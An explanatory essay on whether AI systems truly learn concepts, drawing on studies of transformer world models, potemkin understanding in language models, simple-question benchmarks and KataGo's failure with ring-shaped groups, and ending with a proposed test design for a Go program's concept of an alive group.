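"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes, as its main example, transformers trained on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each trip was written as a list of compass directions between intersections, of which there were 4,580, and the models learned to predict the next turn. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and a third on random walks. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97%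 of new trips. A probe could read the current intersection from each model's activations more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then gave each model pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and were headed to the same destination. In a separate test, they created detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Treated equivalent histories alike | Valid trips without detours | With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 10% chance |
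|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, allowing for traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of disturbance at each turn should affect roughly a third of trips. The first model's share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, so most of the disturbed trips must have failed, although a driver with even a rough map would have found another route.

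Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's routes, and the maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain these streets, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the models made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The test of equivalent histories is strict, though. It uses 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the model fails if it treats even one continuation differently. The random-walk model passed every time when the test covered only the next turn, and it handled detours well, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it lost track of its location half the time.

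The model trained on random walks had 31 times as many training routes as the shortest-route model and was 17 times as large. Size can't be the main reason for its success, because the model trained on routes that allowed for traffic was just as large and did worst of all. The variety of its routes probably mattered more, since random walks include sequences of turns that efficient routes avoid.

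The researchers found the same result in Othello. A version of Othello-GPT trained on random games treated move sequences that led to the same position alike in 98% of cases, while one trained on championship games almost never did. When the researchers replaced about a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the model trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. Good play covers fewer situations than random play, which is also why rings were rare in KataGo's games against itself.

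General-purpose language models had similar trouble with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Orbits without gravity

A formula can also fit scientific data without explaining them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that applied to much else. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

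They trained it on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions were nearly perfect, with an r² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already tracked masses and distances should have needed only a few examples to learn this, but its forces were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best matched its predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

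The orbits may not have contained enough information. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions reveal little about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from each test system in the training examples, so within a system the model only had to track the distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it still got the law wrong. A simple method did recover Newton's law from the same number of examples, although it received the true masses, positions and velocities.

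The transformer was originally trained to predict the next position in an orbit, which requires knowing the orbit's shape and the speed along it, but not the force. It did that extremely well and failed when the researchers gave it a new task. KataGo's failure was worse in this respect, because whether a ring will survive matters in the game it trained to win.

Newton's law of gravitation presumably appears many times in language models' training text. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the size of the force at the other moments. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the law before they could apply it, and the test covered only five solar systems.

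### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Many people can recite a law of physics without knowing when to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that gap in language models.

They begin with the reason exams work on people, which is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions will expose the mistake. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples into haikus and other poems, and let F be the set of ways in which people actually sort them. A set of questions S is a good test for people if, for every f in F,

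f = f* on all of S implies f = f* everywhere

Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of this kind a keystone. A language model might sort examples in a way no person would, so that its f lies outside F. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

The study treated a correct definition as the first sign that a model understood a concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones on request, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

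On average, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified about 28% of the examples in the classification tasks. The published classification rate is 0.55 because it is scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, filled in a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

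*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the original paper's basic assumption. It argues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Its author also wanted a human comparison, though they doubted that people would make mistakes 20 to 30% of the time. They thought doubling the error rates made the models look worse, so the post halves every rate. But the original paper says it doubled only the classification rates, so the post understates the errors in writing and editing.

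The most serious of these problems is the lack of a human comparison, without which we can't tell whether a 40% error rate is unusual. Mancoridis and colleagues did try a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

A more revealing experiment tested whether the models' judgments matched their own output. Each model was asked to write something that either fit a concept or didn't, then to judge in a separate query whether the result fit. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in under 2%.

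A model with an approximate concept could pass this test, because it would accept the bad examples it wrote. GPT-4o's contradictions are more like the answers about the elephant and the cat. GPT-4o had at least two conflicting versions of the concept, and the wording of the task affected which one it used.

Reasoning did not help in another test, in which each model wrote new questions, gave a right or deliberately wrong answer to each, and then graded the answer. The grade differed from the expected one 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. The test counts any error in writing, answering or grading as a misunderstanding, so it can't distinguish a faulty concept from a careless mistake.

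All these models are at least a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study on current ones. *PotARCin* (2026) takes up the idea in a new test of abstract reasoning. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three models gave for their answers to similar puzzles. The models sometimes reached the right answer by a rule that the designers had not intended. People did too, but they still tended to describe such rules in terms of objects, which the models did less often.

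### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* has much newer results. Kelly and colleagues wrote simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and three variations on each. They kept a family of four questions only if at least three of four people solved the original, which left 136 families, or 544 questions. Individual people answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time.

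Every original question had also made at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, the scores show how newer models perform on questions that older ones had failed.

Each model answered each question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

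C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 1 if all six were correct, but only 5/15, or a third, if one was wrong. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the family's score. A model that makes a single mistake in 24 answers therefore scores 96% on the ordinary measure and 33% on the strict one.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 answers in a family right |
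|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, and averaged 86% on the strict measure. No people were tested on the strict measure. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. So these results don't show that the models are less reliable than people.

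Their mistakes are different from people's, though. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on those about arithmetic, symbols and language, while the models did best on arithmetic and symbols and worst on pictures. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a wrong count. (An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases.)

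### Missing concepts or unreliable use?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is how well someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. For example, a person who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong when tired.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability, because they got at least one of 16 answers right in nearly every family. That standard is very low, since a program that guessed correctly one time in four would meet it in 99% of families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which failed almost a third of single tries, met it in 98.8%.

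The pattern of mistakes within families, each made up of four versions of a question, is better evidence. A model without the concept should fail all four versions together. Gemini 4 Carbon got four out of four tries right on 93.8% of questions. If its failures were scattered at random, it should get whole families right 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%, so failing one version was only a weak sign that it would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four versions.

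Some mistakes are failures to use an ability the model has. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different answer.

But unreliable models can still fail in consistent ways, and different companies' models often failed the same version of a question. For one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of its four versions. That version got 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together got only 11. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions followed the same logic.

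The best model in the table, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and giving it four tries raised this only to 97.9%. Nearly all its mistakes came from about a dozen questions that it got wrong almost every time. A few of those questions may have faulty reference answers, but if the mistakes were random slips, the model would have got most of them right on another try.

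This looks more like KataGo's failure with rings than like fatigue. The model handles most versions of a task and consistently fails one that looks equivalent to a person, as we would expect from an approximate concept. But nobody has identified what the failed versions have in common, and in many cases the model may be misreading the picture. For example, a model that miscounts the keys on a key ring by one still has the concept of a number. More reasoning also helped little with questions about pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on arithmetic and symbols, but by only 3.1 on vision.

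Errors like the one about the elephant and the cat still occur. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. These models can usually follow the altered wording, so the familiar version seems to keep them from using an ability they have.

The 544 questions probably understate how badly the models can fail. People wrote them by looking for mistakes in older models, whereas the ring attack came from an adversary that trained against the program it was trying to beat.

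## What evidence would show which game a system has learned?

The choice of test questions matters so much because any finite set of right answers fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines in roughly this way:

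x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. If you meant quus, the right answer now is 5.

Kripke thought this suggestion was crazy but not logically impossible, so some fact about you ought to refute it. The sceptic even grants that you have a perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Kripke argues that quus is still not ruled out by your habits of answering, the simplicity of addition or the idea that you work like an adding machine.

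KataGo's win record, like your list of small sums, fits more than one rule. It fits good Go, and it also fits a rule that departs from good Go when a group closes into a large ring. A million more ordinary wins would still fit both. With KataGo, though, we can find the network's answer to any single position by setting it up and reading the forecast. Nobody can check all of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, but a tester can choose to check ones with large rings.

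Even then, it may be unclear whether a wrong answer is a mistake. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who never carries when adding and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's habits determine what Smith means by "+", then 28 is the correct answer to a different function. Most of us would rather say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. KataGo's judgement of rings can likewise be described as correct for a different game or as a mistake at Go.

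It would help to know whether Smith gets 38 and accepts it after counting out 19 and 19 on paper. More search gives KataGo a similar chance to correct itself, but the amount of search matters. The philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested that what people mean could depend on the answers they would reach by repeating their usual procedures for as long as necessary. Paul Boghossian objected that for very large numbers this would take something like a brain the size of the universe. Anyone with a brain like that could outplay Magnus Carlsen, however little they understand chess now. Likewise, unlimited search would in principle find perfect play with almost any network to guide it. If KataGo corrected its view of a ring after a few hundred visits, that would be some evidence that it had the right idea, whereas a correction that took a trillion visits would be evidence only about the search.

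### Which rule is simpler?

The pointless exception in quus isn't enough to establish that a learner would pick plus, and a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s shows why. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

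Whether "grue" seems more complicated than "green" depends on the language we start with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. In our language, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. "Bleen" means blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that we trust "green" because people have used it in so many past predictions.

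A network has no such history with words, but its design and training play a similar part. Of Wu's two ways of counting liberties, for example, keeping a running total is simpler for the network to compute, even though counting a set of points is simpler on paper. Expecting a system to learn the simplest rule is therefore not much help until we know what is simple for that system.

The features a system relies on can also change with its training. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes image classifiers that labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, where people would go by the shape and call it a cat. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose textures no longer matched the objects in them, the networks began to classify by shape. Adding blur and colour distortions to ordinary pictures had a similar effect. The networks had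 been capable of using shape, but they seldom needed it to classify ordinary photographs.

Simplicity is useful mainly for suggesting which wrong rules to test for. It made rings an obvious thing to test in convolutional networks, but it gave no reason to expect that a transformer would misjudge them too.

### A fatal position in one game in a thousand

Without a suspect, a tester has to wait for the failure to turn up in ordinary play. Suppose a fatal position arises in one game in 1,000, about the most that Wu thinks likely for endangered rings, and a program always loses from it. Against an otherwise equal opponent, its share of wins p is slightly below a half. The difference in Elo ratings is

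d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If the program would otherwise have won half of the affected games, p falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its rating by 0.35 Elo points. If it would have won all of them, p falls to 49.9% and the drop is about 0.7 points. The larger figure is the better estimate for rings, since KataGo was usually far ahead before it lost one.

A flaw this small shows up in ratings only after an enormous number of games. Over n games between equal players, chance alone gives the share of wins a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is twice that size when n is one million. A drop of 0.05 percentage points would need four million games.

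Watching the games is quicker. The chance of seeing the position at least once in n games is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 games and 95% after about 3,000. But the program would lose about 1,500 of those 3,000 games, only about three of them because of the fatal position, and somebody would have to notice what those three losses had in common.

Such a flaw lowers the program's rating only slightly, which also helps to explain why it survives training. A change that fixed the flaw but made the program one Elo point weaker in its other games would lower its overall rating. An adversary steers nearly every game towards the losing position, so it doesn't have to wait long for the position to arise.

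### What counts as a fair comparison with people?

A program that gets a simple position wrong may still know what any beginner knows, because competence (what a system knows) differs from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). An error can be a slip, as when a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim", or it can come from a lack of knowledge, as when a monolingual English speaker can't understand a sentence in Mandarin.

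Firestone argues that psychologists who study infants and animals routinely allow for this difference, while people who compare humans with machines seldom do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in a puppet show they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers had people raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This was much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

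One of Firestone's three proposals for fairer comparisons between people and machines is to give the machine human limits. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In one experiment, researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, so that only changes that survived this step could affect their labels. A picture of a cat that the classifiers labeled a dog under these conditions also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

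Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some classifiers must pick a label from a fixed list, so they label even meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from such labels, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict.

Comparing people with networks sometimes requires different test materials for each. People can recognise a cropped picture until the crop gets too small, and then they suddenly fail. Networks also failed suddenly when tested on crops selected for networks. They had seemed deeply different from people because they got worse gradually on crops that researchers had selected using human results.

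The adversary in the ring attack selected positions that deceive KataGo, so a fair comparison with people would include positions that people find deceptive too. It would also compare similar kinds of thinking. Without search, KataGo's network judges a board in a single pass, which is closer to a person's judgement at a glance than to counting liberties one by one.

Testers can also score machines and other creatures against an inflated idea of human ability, which Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. They can easily do this by comparing a program's worst game with what a rested player would do given plenty of time.

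Some failures remain even with all these precautions. Firestone cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings and pigeons can manage similar tasks. Those networks seem to have lacked the concept of sameness, though another design later succeeded by inefficient brute force.

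KataGo still fails with rings of stones under some of the same precautions. Its network receives the exact position of every stone, so misperceiving the board can't explain the failure, and extra search did not always prevent it. But nobody has run the matching test on humans.

### Do people correct the whole class of mistakes?

People also have persistent blind spots. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. A common reply is that people who are shown such an error correct every case of the same kind, whereas KataGo kept losing ring-shaped groups of stones after training on some examples.

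The illusion only partly supports this reply. After measuring the lines with a ruler, a viewer still sees one as longer, but no longer trusts that impression and will probably answer "equal" for the next such figure, whatever its size or colour. This correction to the viewer's judgement can go too far if the viewer starts to answer "equal" even when the lines are unequal.

Other human failures persist even after correction. English speakers struggle with sentences that have several clauses nested inside each other, although they know all the grammar. Firestone attributes this to limited working memory. Explaining one of these sentences to someone doesn't make the next one easy to follow.

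In Go the evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as Wu's remark that people soon understand the two-headed dragon once someone explains it. Pelrine generalised impressively from a few examples when he beat several programs, but he is a strong player and was learning an attack rather than correcting his own mistake. No one seems to have shown players one lost ring and then tested whether they could judge others.

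The usual comparison is also uneven, because people get explanations in words and KataGo got only positions and results. A fairer test would give people and the program the same examples and then try both on new shapes. KataGo seems likely to do poorly on that test, since training on rings did not protect it from a larger ring. The reply is plausible for mistakes that people can check by counting, but it is still an untested assumption.

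### What can each kind of test show?

Minimal pairs, boards that differ in only one feature, are the most direct test of a suspected fault. If a program repeatedly judges an open ring correctly and the matching closed ring wrongly, as KataGo did in Wu's edited positions, closing the ring probably causes the error. This suggests that the program has learned an approximate version of the concept. Errors on both boards with no clear pattern suggest that it lacks the concept, and correct answers on both show only that this feature doesn't mislead it. A program that called every group alive could get half the boards right, so a pair should count as a pass only if both answers are correct.

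The main danger with minimal pairs is that the edited position may be one that could not have arisen in play. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of an experiment by Lan and colleagues, in which adding two moves to a game made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and in the edited record KataGo appeared to have just chosen a poor move, so it may have been reacting to the false history as much as to the stones.

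A trained adversary can find faults that nobody suspected. If it beats the program but loses to amateurs, it has found a specific weakness. That weakness may not involve a concept. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. To find out whether a concept is involved, a tester has to work out what the lost positions have in common.

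An adversary that fails to win is weaker evidence, because its results set only a lower limit on how badly a perfect opponent could beat the program. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. A better adversary might have raised either figure.

Changing the rules tests whether a concept works outside the game in which the program learned it. RobertJasiek, the sceptic in the forum thread about Pelrine's wins, suggested trying unusual rules and topologies. For example, we could join the left and right edges of the board to make a cylinder. A straight row of 19 stones across the middle would then close into a ring, but anyone who understands liberties could see at once that it still had 38. If a program also got this right, that would be strong evidence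 that it had learned the concept, because no training game had covered this case. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the network's layers may have no way to carry information across the join, just as an Atari agent may be unable to find a paddle that has turned red.

A tester looking for a different goal needs positions where the suspected goal and winning require different moves. Suppose Black can save either a ring worth 40 points or a corner worth 60, and needs the corner to win. A program that plays to win should abandon the ring, while one whose goal is to save large groups should save the ring and lose. But a program that plays to win would also save the ring if it wrongly predicted that the corner was safe. The test is therefore informative only if the program's ownership predictions show that it evaluated both areas correctly.

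Researchers could separate the two explanations more cleanly by copying activations from a board with a broken ring into the network as it evaluates the closed one. If this corrects the forecast, a program that plays to win should defend the ring, while a program with another goal should still let it die. The main risk is that the copied activations encode something cruder, such as "Black is losing", which would lower the forecast on any board. Copying them into a position where the ring is safe would help detect this. Firestone warns that studying a network's insides doesn't avoid the problem of fair comparison, because its activations also depend on its input, and recommends combining such work with tests of behaviour.

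In a repair test, the researcher trains the program on some rings and tests it on others to see whether it learns a general rule or memorises cases. However, training produces a new network, so success may show what the design can learn but little about what the old network had learned. To check, the researcher can train a much weaker network on the same positions. If the strong network needs only a hundredth as many examples as the weak one, it had probably learned most of the concept already.

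The new positions also have to include some from well before the final capture. Soon after KataGo's developers began adding rings, Wu told the forum that the latest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the capture. He expected learning to spread from there to earlier positions. A program could therefore do well on unfamiliar shapes near capture and still fail to detect the danger early enough to avoid it.

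Forgetting is another possibility. In the discussion where Wu explained his hypothesis, another commenter imagined a network that learns that rings in the top left corner are dangerous, starts losing them in the top right, and forgets each lesson as it learns the next. This didn't happen in the nine-round defence, but a tester should still retest the old cases.

### A test for the concept of an alive group

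A full test of whether a Go program has the concept could combine these methods. It could start with races to capture, because counting liberties gives the right answer.

Suppose Black has a ring of stones with no eyes and five liberties, all inside the ring. A white group inside the ring has two eyes, so Black can never capture it. Outside the ring, a white wall cuts it off from Black's other stones. The wall has no eyes either, and all its liberties are on the side away from the ring, so the ring and the wall share no liberties. One side of the ring runs along the edge of the board, so the wall can end there instead of forming a second ring.

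Black moves first and can save the ring only by capturing the wall. The ring has five liberties, so Black wins the race if the wall has five or fewer and loses if it has six or more. The tester sets up versions of this position in which the wall has from two to 14 liberties, and arranges the rest of the board so that the race decides the game. KataGo's input does not mark liberty counts as high as five, so the network has to assess the ring without that information.

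If the network counts liberties correctly, its forecast for the ring should switch from survival to capture when the wall goes from five liberties to six. If it counts each of the ring's liberties twice, as it might on Wu's account, the switch should come when the wall goes from ten to eleven. If it has no working concept of a race, the forecast should have no consistent switching point, and it should change when the tester rotates the board or alters settled stones far away.

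The same races would then use other families of positions:

- lines and branching groups with five liberties, to check that the program can judge ordinary races
- closed rings, each paired with a copy that has a diagonal break but the same liberties and the same winner
- strange shapes without loops, such as spirals and combs that fill a quarter of the board
- rings that are safe because they win the race or have two eyes, to catch a program that has merely learned to fear rings
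- boards where saving the ring wins the game, and others where it loses

Each family should have about 300 independently built positions, counting the eight rotations and reflections of a board as one. A program with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a mistake. Wherever counting isn't enough to check the answers, the tester should use an exact solver rather than another Go network, which might share the weakness. The tester should run the program first without search and then with increasing numbers of visits.

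For the repair stage, a copy of the network would train on small, roughly square rings within ten moves of capture. The held-out set would contain large oblong rings, rings in the corners, figures of eight, rings linked by bamboo joints and rings around a ko fight, some 30 moves or more from capture. Earlier repairs have failed against large rings and bamboo joints. A second team that hadn't seen the list would train an adversary against the repaired network and add whatever it found to the held-out set.

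The human control group needs to be tested as carefully as the program. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) deals with this side of such studies. The group could include 40 people who have played for a few months, 40 strong amateurs and as many professionals as will take part. They would judge the same boards in a mixed order, without knowing that the study was about rings, and would choose between "survives" and "dies", as the program does. They would have five seconds for half the boards, for comparison with the network alone, and up to five minutes for the rest, for comparison with the program using search. Another set of boards would contain positions that strong players are known to misjudge, to balance the positions that came from attacks on KataGo.

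Everyone would then see six rings with the correct results. Half of the players, like the network, would get nothing else, and the others would also get a short explanation. Their answers on the held-out shapes would show whether people correct their judgments of the whole class, and how much of that correction depends on being told the reason. If players with a few months' experience misjudged most of the closed rings, it would be wrong to describe the program as missing a beginner's concept.

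The three readings lead to different results:

| Measurement | Missing concept | Approximate concept | Different goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races with lines and branches | No steady switching point | Switch between five and six | Switch between five and six |
| Races with closed rings | No steady switching point | Switch consistently late | Switch between five and six |
| Strange shapes without loops | Many errors | Few errors | Few errors |
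| Ring that Black must save to win | Erratic play and forecasts | Neglects it, predicts survival | Neglects it, predicts capture |
| Same ring, with more search | Mixed results | Saves it more often | Still neglects it |
| Same ring, after copying activations | No consistent effect | Saves it | Forecast was already right |

The results of the repair stage are harder to interpret. If a few examples were enough to fix the held-out rings, the program probably had a nearly correct concept. Repairs to KataGo have so far produced slow and patchy improvement, which could mean that the concept is missing or that the network has an approximate rule that is hard to replace. Comparing the strong network with the weaker one would help. If both needed about as many examples, the strong network's existing knowledge of groups was of little use with rings.

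A real program may not fit any column neatly, so the researchers should choose their thresholds before they begin. They might count the concept as approximate if the program got fewer than 5% of the strange shapes wrong but more than half of the doomed rings. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a program that got 20% of the strange shapes and 60% of the rings wrong would fall between the first two readings.

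Even if a program passed every test, Kripke's problem would remain, because some other rule could agree with the right one on every board tested and differ elsewhere. The second team's adversary makes that less likely but can't rule it out. The human study and the adversary would take most of the effort. The races would take much less, because KataGo is open source and anyone with a home computer could measure where its forecast switches.
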